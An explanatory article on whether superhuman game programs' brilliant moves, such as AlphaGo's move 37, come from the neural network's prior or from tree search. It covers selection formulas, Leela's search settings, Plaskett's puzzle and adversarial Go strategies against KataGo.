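# Whether game agents' brilliant moves come from network intuition or from tree search

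## How a game agent chooses a move, and what counts as brilliant

AlphaGo, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero are programs that play board games at a superhuman level. AlphaGo plays Go, Leela plays chess, and AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Each combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes in a position and returns a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses those outputs to try out continuations, often thousands of them, before the program chooses a move. In normal play both parts influence every move, so it is hard to tell which part a particular move came from.

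The question usually comes up when a program plays a move no expert expected. The best-known case is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's own history of the program, puts the chance of that move at 1 in 10,000. Observers may credit such a move to the network's trained intuition or to calculation by the search. Either claim can be checked because the network and the search are separable parts of the program.

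### The network and the search

Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* describes the network's two outputs. The policy output, or prior, is a probability distribution over the legal moves. The value is the expected result on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). Both come from one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output, but the prior may favour one move while the values of the positions that follow favour another.

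Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, ran Leela on the non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces, for which a tablebase (a database of exhaustively solved positions) gives the true result of every move. In one of these positions, the side to move wins by moving its queen to g1 but only draws by moving it to a1. Leela's prior ranked the drawing move higher, at 0.1065 compared with 0.0974 for the winning move.

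Monte Carlo tree search starts from the current position, the root of the tree, and repeats four steps. Each round is a visit.

1. Select. The search follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers: the average value found beneath that move so far, and an exploration bonus that grows with the prior and shrinks as visits pile up. At the outset there are no averages to tell the moves apart, so the prior decides, and the queen move to a1 gets its try before the move to g1.
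2. Expand. The search adds the position after that move to the tree.
3. Evaluate. The network runs on the new position and returns a value, here 0.0067, almost exactly a draw. It also returns priors for the opponent's replies, which later visits will use.
4. Back up. The search carries the value back to the root and updates the move's average and its visit count.

When a visit goes to g1 instead, it returns a value of 0.3477. The exploration bonus still favours a1, but the gap between the averages outweighs it, and Haque and colleagues found that the winning move had the best evaluation after only a few visits. Further visits to g1 explore the opponent's replies and the answers to them, so the average is based on longer and longer lines. When the node budget (the number of positions the search may examine) runs out, the program plays the root move with the most visits.

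Search corrected the network's prior here, but it did so by applying the network's value output one move further on. Much of what people attribute to search likewise comes from both the search and the network.

The prior matters even when it is wrong about the best move, because it determines how the search distributes a limited number of visits. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine of the time, examined 70 million. Stockfish used a handcrafted evaluation and an alpha-beta search, which assumes the best reply at every turn, whereas AlphaZero averages the evaluations of the positions it searches. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish, and Silver and colleagues attribute this to the network's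 selectivity about which moves to search.

### How the programs differ

The original AlphaGo, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), used policy networks to select moves and value networks to evaluate positions. The policy network was first trained to predict human experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. The search evaluated positions by combining the value network with rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end.

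*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which dropped the human games and the rollouts and merged the two networks into one with two outputs. AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, starting from random play. AlphaZero applied the same design to chess and shogi, where the value has to allow for draws.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source reproduction of AlphaZero that runs on volunteers' computers. Its developers have since replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, split the value into separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and added an output that estimates how many moves remain. They also changed the provisional score of unvisited moves, which affects how soon the search first tries a move with a low prior.

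What a low prior means depends on how the network was trained. AlphaGo's policy network first learned from human games, so a low prior partly reflects how rarely experts choose such a move. In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and Leela's self-play networks, the training targets come from the program's own earlier searches, so a low prior reflects how little weight those searches gave to such moves.

### Two kinds of surprise

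A brilliant move is a strong move that is also surprising. It can be surprising because human experts didn't expect it or because the network's prior gave it a low probability. People tend to conflate these two kinds of surprise.

Definitions of a brilliant move for human players vary. Chess.com's help page *How are moves classified?* defines it as a good piece sacrifice that doesn't leave the player in a bad position, made when the player wasn't already winning easily without it. Quiet moves don't qualify. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, collected 820 moves that users of the chess site Lichess had marked as brilliant with two exclamation points. They evaluated each move with search trees of 10 to 100,000 nodes, once with a Leela network and once with Maia, a network of the same design trained to imitate human players. The brilliant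 moves tended to look worse than other annotated moves with 10 nodes, but better with more nodes. Maia still underrated them even in large trees.

A move's strength only weakly predicted whether annotators called it brilliant. A classifier given only the engines' final win estimates reached 61% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, while the best model, which also used the shape of the search trees, reached 79%. The annotators were anonymous Lichess users, so the result reflects their taste and may not hold for grandmasters.

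It is easier to measure how unexpected a move is to the network, using the move's prior, which is the probability the network gives it before search. A low prior marks a surprising move, though there is no agreed cut-off. The endgame move to g1 hardly counts, since its prior was within a hundredth of the rival move's.

A move can surprise human experts even if the network gave it a high prior probability, and a move with a low prior can be one that experts expect. AlphaGo Zero eventually preferred new joseki (standard corner sequences) that professionals had not known. The program usually chose these moves in self-play, and because its network trains on the choices of its search, their prior was presumably high. More generally, Silver and colleagues found that the larger AlphaGo Zero network's top-ranked move matched the professional's in only 51.3% of positions from professional games.

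The reverse case is a move that any club player would find but the network rates low. Ladders, long zigzag captures that can cross the whole board, are among the first things a human learns in Go, yet AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. Until then, the network could have rated a routine ladder move low. In chess, Haque and colleagues' weak Leela network, an early snapshot after 60 training updates, chose a move that worsened the result in 69 of 24,692 positions with king and rook against king, an ending that beginners study.

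### Testing where a move came from

The test of whether a move came from the network or the search has two parts. The first is to remove the search and see whether the network still plays the move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Overview*, the engine has two modes that allow this. The "policyhead" mode evaluates one position and plays the move with the highest prior, while the "valuehead" mode evaluates every position one move ahead and plays the move with the best value. In the queen endgame, the prior ranks a1 above g1, but comparing the values one move ahead reverses that order.

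In the second half of the test, the experimenter keeps the search but gives every legal move the same prior probability, or mixes the prior with noise, and checks whether the search still finds the move. AlphaGo Zero's developers made a milder change during self-play. They replaced a quarter of the prior at the root with random noise so that the search might try any move but could still reject the bad ones. Flattening the prior leaves the value estimates in place, so a move that the search still finds comes from search and value together. Flattening also spreads the visits across more moves, so a search that misses the move at 800 visits may only need more of them, perhaps 8,000.

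| Top move of the raw network? | Choice of the normal search? | Choice of the search with a flat prior? | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Either part is enough |
| Yes | Yes | No | The network's prior |
| No | Yes | Yes | Search, working from the value |
| No | Yes | No | Both: the prior earns the move its visits and the search promotes it |
| Yes | No | Either | The network, which the search overrules |
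| No | No | Yes | Search could find the move, but the low prior starves it of visits |
| No | No | No | Neither part, at this node budget |

The endgame study includes several of these outcomes. In one position, search promoted the queen move to g1. In another, the pawn move to d4 wins and had the highest prior, but a drawing king move had the better value (0.1457 against 0.1053). The search chose the draw at every budget up to 1,600 visits and settled on the winning pawn move from 2,700 visits on. In a third position, the prior and the value both favoured a drawing king move over two that win, so the raw network and the search both chose wrongly, and the search needed about 12,000 visits to recover. Whether both miss a move therefore always depends on the search budget.

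Haque and colleagues compared a weak network with a strong one, which comes close to flattening the prior. In endings with queen against rook, the strong network without search made 4,011 mistakes in about 1.58 million positions, and the weak network with 400 visits made 3,750. Search slightly more than made up for the missing training. It did not make up for it when each side had a pawn, where the weak network with search made 41,763 mistakes and the strong one without search made 20,884. Exchanging the networks changes the value as well as the prior, so these figures don't show which of the two outputs made the difference.

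The network may compute a move internally but drop it before the output, and the test cannot detect this. Researchers have to look inside the network to find such a move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that Leela's network represents future optimal moves in its internal activations, so its top move may not reflect everything it has computed.

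### Elo ratings, puzzles and principal variations

Elo ratings measure playing strength from game results. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 200 points gives an expected score of roughly 75%. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, and AlphaGo Master, its strongest predecessor, was rated 4,858. That gap gives Zero an expected score of about 87%, and it won 89 games in a 100-game match against Master.

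Frequent draws keep Elo gaps small in chess. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, but that 64% score corresponds to a gap of only about 100 Elo points. Elo also averages over whole games, so a program can gain hundreds of points and still miss a particular brilliant move.

A chess puzzle tests a single decision, and it is most useful when exactly one move wins, because it is then clear whether the program found it. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) requires the best move to beat the second-best by at least 0.5 in winning chances, on a scale that a follow-up paper gives as −1 to 1. The move must also be counter-intuitive, which is measured mainly by critical depth, the search depth at which Stockfish first finds the solution. The follow-up, *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026), gives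 the counter-intuitiveness score as 0.8 × (critical depth / 50) − 0.1 × (value of any captured piece / 9), and a position passes if it scores above 0.1. A solution that captures nothing therefore needs a critical depth of at least 7, and one that captures a queen needs at least 13. Only 2.1% of the puzzles in the Lichess collection meet the criterion of Feng and colleagues.

Critical depth uses shallow search as a rough proxy for human intuition. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the paper that introduced Maia, Stockfish matched human players' moves between 33% and 41% of the time, and the version that searched to depth 15 matched them more often than the versions limited to depth 1 or 5. So a puzzle can be hard for a shallow engine without being surprising to a person. Critical depth also doesn't measure a Leela network's prior, which has to be checked separately.

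A puzzle's solution usually takes several moves. The best line of play for both sides is called the principal variation, and in a Monte Carlo tree one can find it by following the most-visited move from each position. Feng and colleagues examine this line when they check that a solution is unique. One of their puzzles begins with a rook check that leaves both white rooks undefended. Black takes one, and White answers with a slow queen move to a1 that offers the other. The check looks like a blunder to anyone who hasn't seen the queen move, so a program that plays the check for the right reason must represent the queen move in its search tree or inside its network.

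## How tree search raises or misses a move the network rates low

In the queen endgame, the winning move and the main alternative had almost the same prior, so the search tried both within a few visits. With a sacrifice whose prior is 0.01, the search may make hundreds of visits before first trying it, and by then the program may have to move. Whether the search ends up choosing such a move depends on how soon it first visits the move and what value the network then returns.

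### The selection rule

At each position in the tree, the search follows the legal move with the highest score:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average of the values found so far beneath the move, from the point of view of the player making it.
- P is the move's prior.
- N is the number of visits that all moves in the position have received together.
- n is the number of visits this particular move has received.
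- c sets the weight of exploration. A higher c spreads the visits across more moves.

Silver and colleagues used this rule in AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero and Leela kept it with small changes. The term after the plus sign is the exploration bonus. Visiting a move shrinks its bonus through 1 + n, while visiting other moves raises it through √N. Since √N has no upper limit, the search will eventually visit every legal move whose prior isn't zero.

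The first visit may come much later. An unvisited move has no average yet, so the program gives it a starting value, which Leela's developers call first-play urgency. If that value is *d* below the leading move's score, the bonus has to reach *d* before the move gets a visit. That takes roughly (*d* / (c · P))² visits to other moves, so a move with half the prior needs four times as many.

The program plays the root move with the most visits, which may not be the move with the highest average score. An average may come from a single run of the network, whereas a move normally has to score well over a long stretch of the search to collect the most visits.

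### A worked example

Suppose a position offers a quiet move A, with a prior of 0.60 and a value of 0.10, and a sacrifice B, with a prior of 0.01. Suppose also that c is 1.5 and an unvisited move starts 0.33 below A's value, so B starts at −0.23. When the search finally tries B, the network returns a value of 0.50.

| Visits so far | Score of A | Score of B | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | −0.08 | A |
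| 400 | 0.14 | 0.07 | A |
| 598 | 0.1367 | 0.1368 | B, for the first time |
| 599 | 0.14 | 0.68 | B |
| 1,197 | 0.15 | 0.50 | B, which now has more visits than A |

The search first visits B after about 600 visits to A. Every visit then goes to B, which overtakes A in visit count at about 1,200 total visits. A's bonus recovers so slowly that A gets its next visit only after about 71,000.

With a budget of 800 visits, the program would still play A, which would have about 600 visits to B's 200, even though B's average would be 0.50 and A's 0.10. Leela might stop before it tries B, because its default settings end the search once no other move can overtake the leader in visits. If every visit goes to A, that happens by about visit 400.

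If B's prior is 0.0001, the search first tries it only after about 4.9 million visits to other moves. Lowering the prior by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001, makes the wait about 8,000 times longer.

The example keeps both values fixed, but in a real search they change as the tree grows. It also leaves out the other legal moves, which hold the remaining 0.39 of the prior and would take some of the visits. Leela subtracts its deduction from the position's average value, not from A's value, and the Leela Chess Zero primer explains that the deduction depends on how much of the prior the visited moves hold. Real programs also send positions to the network in batches, so they choose some visits before they have the results of earlier ones.

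Treating c as a constant is the simplification that matters most, because in AlphaZero and Leela c grows with the number of visits. Leela adds 3.894 · ln((1 + N + 38,739) / 38,739) to its initial value. If B has a prior of 0.01, this makes little difference, since the search first tries B after about 560 visits instead of 600. With a prior of 0.0001, it first tries B after about 175,000 visits instead of 4.9 million. A search of a few thousand visits would still end long before that.

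### When the first visit is enough

B was easy to rescue because, as in the queen endgame, the value output recognised the position one move later.

In chess puzzles, search often finds the correct move when the network prefers a wrong one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's raw network picks the wrong first move. In 97.0% of them, the value output gives better winning chances after the correct move than after the network's preferred move. With the search settings used for Leela's training games, the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. With ordinary match settings and 800 nodes, the engine played it in 97.8%.

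These puzzles suit the search, however. The median prior of the correct move is 0.159, about 16 times B's. Sandmann and colleagues also kept only puzzles in which the network gives more than 50% to each of the solver's later moves, once the earlier ones have been played. So the search has to overcome the network's priors only at the root, and they guide it well from there.

The training search missed the solution in 49 puzzles, although Stockfish confirms that the solution wins in all of them. Sandmann and colleagues found that in most of these puzzles, the value output rates the position after the correct move as losing. The search tries the move, gets a low value and uses its visits on other moves.

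### When the payoff lies deep in the tree

B's first visit could instead return −0.30, because the network evaluates the sacrifice as a blunder and the win appears only several moves later. With c constant, B would then get its second visit after about 3,100 total visits. If its average stayed at −0.30, it would get its tenth after about 72,000, or about 19,000 if c grows as it does in Leela. Ten visits produce a very small tree beneath B, which may not include the winning line.

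Averaging slows the recovery further. Suppose nine visits beneath B return −0.30 and the tenth reaches a checkmate worth 1. B's average rises only to −0.17, still well below A's. Later visits concentrate on the mating line and gradually pull the average up. An alpha-beta search, by contrast, passes a forced mate's full value to the root at once. Leela narrows this gap with an option that Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* calls sticky endgames. The option is on by default, and when a position in the tree allows a checkmate, it replaces the network's estimate for that position with the certain result.

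A mild case of this occurred in Haque and colleagues' endgame study, where the search settled on the winning pawn move to d4 only after 2,700 visits.

The search applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, so it can leave a strong reply with a tiny prior out of the tree until the opponent plays it. This may have happened to AlphaGo with Lee Sedol's move 78 in their fourth game.

Researchers are still revising the rule. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) studies versions that keep the prior but also account for how much the values beneath a move vary. This could matter for sacrifices, since a move that mostly looks bad but occasionally wins outright can have the same average value as one that is always slightly bad.

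### Settings that protect unlikely moves

Developers can make the search try low-rated moves sooner, and Leela's developers do this much more in training than in match play. Sandmann and colleagues list both sets of settings for the network they studied.

| Setting | Self-play training | Match play (defaults) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise mixed into the root priors | 10% | None |
| Policy temperature (flattens the priors) | 1.45 | 1.359 |
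| Initial c at the root | 2.0 | 1.745 |
| Initial c deeper in the tree | 1.32 | 1.745 |
| Starting value of an unvisited root move | 1, a certain win | Position's average, less a reduction of 0.33 |
| Starting value of an unvisited move deeper in the tree | Position's average, less a reduction of 0.26 | Position's average, less a reduction of 0.33 |
| Early stop | When more visits barely change the distribution at the root | When no move can overtake the leader |

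The starting value given to unvisited moves at the root has the strongest effect. In training, each of these moves counts as a certain win until the network has evaluated it, so in practice every legal move gets at least one visit, whatever its prior. Sacrifice B would get its first visit within the first few dozen visits, even with a prior of 0.0001. If the network then evaluated B at 0.50, the search would find it in training but could miss it in a match.

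That early visit also matters because the training search ends once the distribution stops changing. The search checks for this every 100 visits, and on the 8,648 puzzles it stopped after a median of 861 visits. If A took every visit from the start, the distribution would soon stop changing, and the search could end before visiting B.

Root noise can raise a low-rated move by chance. The program draws random numbers that add up to 1, one for each legal move, and blends them with the priors. In Leela's training games, the blend is 90% prior and 10% noise. If B has a prior of 0.0001 and draws a tenth of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.01, and the search first tries it after about 600 visits instead of millions. Most draws give most moves next to nothing, so the noise helps over many games but can't be relied on in any one game. In AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues adjusted the noise to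 the typical number of legal moves in each type of game.

The policy temperature, T, brings the priors closer together without changing their order. It raises each prior to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the worked example, A's prior is 60 times B's. At Leela's match setting of 1.359, the ratio falls to about 20, and at the training setting of 1.45 to about 17. An older options page from Leela Chess Zero gives a default of 2.20, which would reduce the ratio to about 6.

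Root noise and the generous starting value apply only to the first move of a line. They don't help the search find an unlikely sacrifice that comes two moves after a quiet first move. Whether the search finds that sacrifice depends on the temperature, c and the ordinary starting value.

These settings have changed over the years, and accounts of them conflict. Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) puts AlphaZero's starting value at −1, a certain loss, while the developers' later primer puts it at 0, a draw. The two may use different scales, since 0 means a loss on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worked example, B's first visit would come after about 140 visits with a starting value of 0 and after about 5,500 with −1. According to the 2018 post, c was 2.5 in AlphaZero and had long been 3.4 in Leela. With c at 3.4 and the original starting value, B would get its first visit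 after only about 200. So a claim that search found or missed a particular move holds only for a particular version and its settings.

### Plaskett's puzzle

In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) tested Stockfish 14 and Leela on a famous position composed by Gijs van Breukelen. The grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to the players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it.

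White is far behind in material but can force checkmate. The winning line starts with two knight checks, followed by a bishop check on c2 that gives up the knight. It also involves underpromotion, where a pawn that reaches the last rank becomes a piece other than a queen. The original position had a flaw that let Black escape the mate, so the main test used a corrected version with a forced mate in 15.

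Stockfish found the mate after about 24 minutes and nearly 1.9 billion positions. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding it. Leela gave White a 4.9% chance of winning after the correct first move and ranked three other moves higher.

Maharaj and colleagues attribute Leela's failure partly to the prior. The network gave the winning knight check a prior of 7.4% and a knight capture on e3 a prior of 15.8%, and 92.5% of the positions Leela searched followed the capture. They add that the line gives no sign of success along the way. White is losing on material when it sacrifices the knight, and a search has to reach the checkmate before the sacrifice looks good. (Their list of Leela's five best-rated moves oddly leaves out the capture on e3, which is hard to square with its share of the search.)

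A prior of 7.4% is not especially low, however, and the first move also received 7.4% of the search, or about 4.4 million positions. In the line Leela considered best after the first knight check, White also gives the second check but then promotes a pawn instead of sacrificing. The search therefore found the first two moves but missed the third, where the root protections would not have helped even if they had been switched on.

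When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for Leela, it found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions, not many more than the 4.4 million it had already searched after that move. Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same position. Leela's network therefore made its search far more efficient once it was searching the right move, and a somewhat larger search might have solved the whole puzzle.

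Stockfish also nearly missed the solution. Like Leela, it searches some moves less deeply than others, and it probably placed the knight sacrifice late in its list of moves to search because other moves leave White with more material. In the original version of the puzzle, the winning move wasn't among its top five at a search depth of 30 and became its first choice only at depth 39.

The two engines are hard to compare because Leela runs on graphics processors and Stockfish on CPUs. As a baseline, Maharaj and colleagues used the speeds from a computer chess tournament in March 2021, where Stockfish searched about a thousand times as many positions per second as Leela. In their test, Stockfish searched only about 32 times as many positions in total. By that standard, Leela had about 34 times the computing power it would have had under tournament conditions, so a shortage of hardware doesn't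 explain the result.

Maharaj and colleagues conclude that a broad, efficient search may still be the more robust design, but one position composed to defeat its solvers is weak evidence for that. Stockfish had also used a small neural network for evaluation since version 12, so the contest wasn't purely between calculation and intuition. The researchers suggest training Leela on forced checkmates, which should improve its prior. They also speculate that a program could first predict likely mating positions and then search for a way to reach them, as Tal may have done.

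The test is from September 2021, before Leela moved to transformers, and the search settings have also changed since then, so the figure of 60 million positions is little guide to how a current version would do. A similar problem still appears in the later study by Sandmann and colleagues, where the training search missed 49 winning moves, most of them because the position looks lost until the search has gone deep enough.

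### KataGo's cyclic groups

More search helps when the network's errors disappear a few moves later, but much less when the network makes the same mistake throughout the tree. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program that combines a network with tree search as AlphaZero does, has a weakness of this kind.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo. Its main strategy is to draw KataGo into forming a cyclic group, a chain of stones that closes into a ring, and then to surround and capture the whole ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack could still win when KataGo used ten million visits per move, compared with the 1,600 per move that AlphaGo Zero used in its training games.

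The selection rule explains why even a large search can fail. Suppose the value output rates the ring as safe whatever KataGo plays. A move that rescues the ring then gets no better average than a move on the other side of the board, and extra visits only repeat the wrong estimate. Averaging can't cancel these errors because they all overrate the ring's safety. The averages change only when lines in the tree reach the capture, where the loss is plain on the board. A larger search reaches the capture earlier in the game, which may save some games, but even then it may be too late to rescue the ring.

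In Plaskett's puzzle, Leela found the mate when it started from the position one move later. KataGo's weakness is harder to fix because the network misjudges a whole class of positions, and the opponent can steer the game towards them. One of the attack's developers, a Go expert, learned to use it without a computer and won convincingly against a range of superhuman Go programs, so other programs share the weakness.

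KataGo's team responded with adversarial training, adding positions from such attacks to the training data to teach the network to judge them correctly. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained networks. A new cyclic attack won 65% of its games against a network from December 2023 that used 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and another to the training data. An attack using a larger, oblong ring then won 56% of its games against a network from May 2024 that used 65,536 visits per move.

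The drop from 65% to 56% doesn't measure the effect of extra search, because both the attacker and the network had changed. The attacks won less often than the original one had against a network without adversarial training, which suggests this defence makes them harder to carry out. The defence hadn't removed the weakness by mid-2024, though, and a human player can easily handle the shapes inside these rings.

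## AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee Sedol's move 78

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in Seoul, winning four of five games. Two moves became famous. AlphaGo played move 37 in the second game, which it won, and Lee played move 78 in the fourth, his only win. DeepMind gave both moves a probability of 1 in 10,000, but the figure matters differently for each because move 37 was one of AlphaGo's own options at the root of its search tree, while move 78 was a reply that the search had to anticipate.

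### Move 37 in the second game

AlphaGo played Black in game 2, on 10 March. Move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, a stone placed diagonally next to one of Lee's to press it towards the edge. Players rarely do this so far from the edge, because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory there. The commentators couldn't tell whether the move was good, and Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. He resigned after 211 moves.

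*AlphaGo Don’t Care* (Kierulf, 2016), an informal comment by a developer of Go software, connects move 37 with two earlier moves. At move 15, AlphaGo threatened to cut two of Lee's stones apart, much sooner than professionals would. It reinforced the area at move 29. Move 37, a shoulder hit, then made the earlier moves work together and helped produce about ten points of territory.

Move 37 didn't decide the game by itself. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a draft blog post written during the match, some expert commentators thought Lee was ahead at times after it. The American Go E-Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said AlphaGo was confident of winning from about the middle of the game, when the professional commentators couldn't tell who was leading. So the experts had trouble judging the whole position, not just move 37.

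### What the 1 in 10,000 figure measures

After the match, Google wrote that, "based on our data", move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Google DeepMind's current page gives the chance of the move "being used" and doesn't mention a human. Readers could take this to mean that AlphaGo had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move, which is a different claim.

Google's post doesn't name the network behind the figure, but AlphaGo had a policy network that estimated how likely a human was to play each move. Silver and colleagues trained it on about 30 million positions from games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS Go server. It predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time in positions it hadn't seen. If the figure came from this network or its successor, "a human" means a strong player on an online server, and Lee's own chance of playing the move could have been higher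 or lower. The figure is also a prediction, not a measure of how often people actually played the move from that position.

Low probabilities are common in Go. The network's probabilities have to add up to 1, and it gives most of the total to a few natural moves, so many of the others end up with almost nothing. At move 37, about 325 points on the board were empty, so someone choosing among them at random would have been about 30 times as likely to play the shoulder hit as the network's figure of 1 in 10,000 implies. Most moves with such low probabilities are bad, and move 37 was unusual because it turned out to be good.

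The figure therefore measures how surprising the move was to people. It also measures how unlikely the move was under AlphaGo's prior if the same network supplied that prior, as it did in the version that Silver and colleagues described in 2016, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. Silver and colleagues' later paper on AlphaGo Zero describes the version that played in Seoul as similar in most respects but with larger networks. The prior in Seoul was probably also an estimate of human play, though the later paper doesn't state this explicitly.

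The figure can't show that AlphaGo's value network rated the move poorly. In 2016 the value network was a separate network with a different task, predicting the winner. A move that hardly any human would play can still lead to a position that the value network rates as good on its first evaluation.

### The parts of the 2016 program

AlphaGo's search combined three trained parts: the human-imitation network, the value network and a much faster policy for playing out games.

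Silver and colleagues also had a stronger policy network than the one they used for the prior. They improved a copy of the imitation network through games against earlier versions of itself, until it beat the original in more than 80% of their games. The search still did better with the original. They suggest this may be because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while the improved network concentrates on a single best move. AlphaGo's prior was therefore closer to human play than it had to be, which made a non-human move such as move 37 more likely to start with a low prior probability.

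The improved policy still contributed through the value network. For the 2015 version, Silver and colleagues had the policy play over 30 million games against itself, then trained the value network to predict the winner from one position per game. An earlier attempt that used many positions from each human game had worked badly because the network memorised the results. For the Seoul version, the team trained the value network on fast games that the full program played against itself, and repeated this several times. The network's evaluation of the position after move 37 may therefore have reflected what AlphaGo's searches had found in other games.

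The rollouts used the third part, a simple policy based on small patterns of stones. It predicted only 24.2% of expert moves, but it took 2 microseconds to choose a move, while the imitation network took 3 milliseconds.

The search combined the result of each rollout with the value network's estimate:

V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z

Here *v* is the value network's estimate, *z* is the rollout's result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and λ sets the balance between them. Silver and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which weighted the two equally. The single-machine version had an Elo rating of 2,890 with this mixture, 2,416 with rollouts alone and 2,177 with the value network alone. When they kept both kinds of evaluation but replaced the imitation network's prior with a cruder one based on patterns, the rating fell to 2,077.

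The rollouts make it harder to credit move 37 to either intuition or calculation. A rollout is calculation in that it plays the game forward, but its moves are quick guesses and its result is partly luck. AlphaGo Zero and Leela don't use rollouts, so testing those programs can't reproduce this part of AlphaGo's decision.

### How move 37 could have won the search

AlphaGo used essentially the same selection rule as its successors, with the exploration weight c set to 5 in the match against Fan Hui. Suppose the leading move in game 2 had a score of 0.1, slightly better than even, and an unvisited move started at 0. If move 37 had a prior of 0.0001, the search would first try it after about 40,000 visits to other moves.

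How soon the search returned to move 37 would depend partly on luck. Suppose the value network rated the position after the move at 0.2. If the first rollout ended in a win, the move's average would be 0.6 and the search would return to it at once. If the rollout ended in a loss, the average would be −0.4, and the search would return to it only after about 4 million visits.

The prior may not have been 0.0001, because AlphaGo adjusted the imitation network's probabilities before using them. Silver and colleagues give the adjustment as a softmax temperature of 0.67, which can be read in two ways. If the program raised each probability to the power 0.67, unlikely moves gained probability relative to likely ones. If 0.67 is a temperature in the usual sense, the power is 1/0.67, or about 1.5, and unlikely moves lost probability relative to likely ones. The table compares the two readings, leaving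 out the final step that makes the priors add up to 1.

| Treatment of the 1 in 10,000 figure | Approximate prior | Visits before the first try | Visits before the second try, if the first rollout is a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened (power 0.67) | 0.002 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Unchanged | 0.0001 | 40,000 | 4 million |
| Sharpened (power 1.5) | 0.000001 | 400 million | 40 billion |

AlphaGo had enough time per move for the number of visits in each of the first two rows. Silver and colleagues report about 1,000 rollouts a second for each processor thread, and the distributed version had 1,202 processors, so it could play perhaps 1.2 million a second under ideal conditions. At that speed, 40,000 visits take a fraction of a second and 4 million take a few seconds, but 400 million take more than five minutes. Hassabis records in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) that both players used their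 full two hours in game 2, so AlphaGo averaged more than a minute per move. The Seoul version ran on different hardware, so these are only orders of magnitude. Still, they make it hard to explain how AlphaGo could have played the move with the sharpened prior, unless the value of the leading move was very close to that of an untried one.

After the search first tried move 37, AlphaGo would have judged it by one run of the value network and up to 40 rollouts, because the published version didn't add a position to the tree until the search had visited it more than 40 times. Once the position was in the tree, the imitation network proposed replies for Lee and the search looked further ahead. Move 37 then had to keep a better average than the other candidate moves for long enough to collect the most visits.

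AlphaGo extended its search if the most-visited move didn't also have the highest average value, which helped moves discovered late in the search. Leela's default early stop has no such rule.

These steps could have led AlphaGo to choose the move in several ways. The value network may have rated the resulting position highly on the first visit, so that the search had to do little more than try the move. The rollouts may have favoured it. Or the first estimates may have been ordinary, and the advantage appeared only when the search explored Lee's replies. Much of the credit would go to the network in the first case, even though the prior was tiny, and much more would go to the search in the third.

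In an informal analysis, *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable*, Bailey (2017) argues that the high estimate for move 37 must have come from the value network. Bailey reasons that the move needed a very high average evaluation to overcome its low prior, and that the fast rollout policy could not have supplied it because that policy had learned from human games. The first claim is broadly right, though the average only had to be better than those of the rival moves. The second is weaker, because the rollout policy didn't have to suggest move 37. The rollouts started after the search had played it, and ordinary human-looking play from there could have won most of the games for Black.

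Bailey also asks whether AlphaGo would have played the move again in the same position, and points out that the search may never have tried it. Inside the tree, the search always follows the highest score, but the rollouts are random, the network receives each position in a randomly chosen rotation or reflection, and many threads search in parallel. If the leading moves at the root were close, another run could have ended with a different move.

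### What DeepMind said about the move

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, told reporters that the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37, but played it after looking ahead. This supports the view that the imitation network alone wouldn't have chosen the move. But that search relied on the value network and rollouts, so Silver's account doesn't show how deep it had to go before the move became attractive.

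Hassabis's comments were more general. After game 2 he mentioned AlphaGo's "surprising and beautiful moves", a description he credited to the commentators. In its post at the end of the match, Google praised AlphaGo's ability to look across the whole board and find moves that humans have learned to avoid. A good value network or a wide search could account for this ability.

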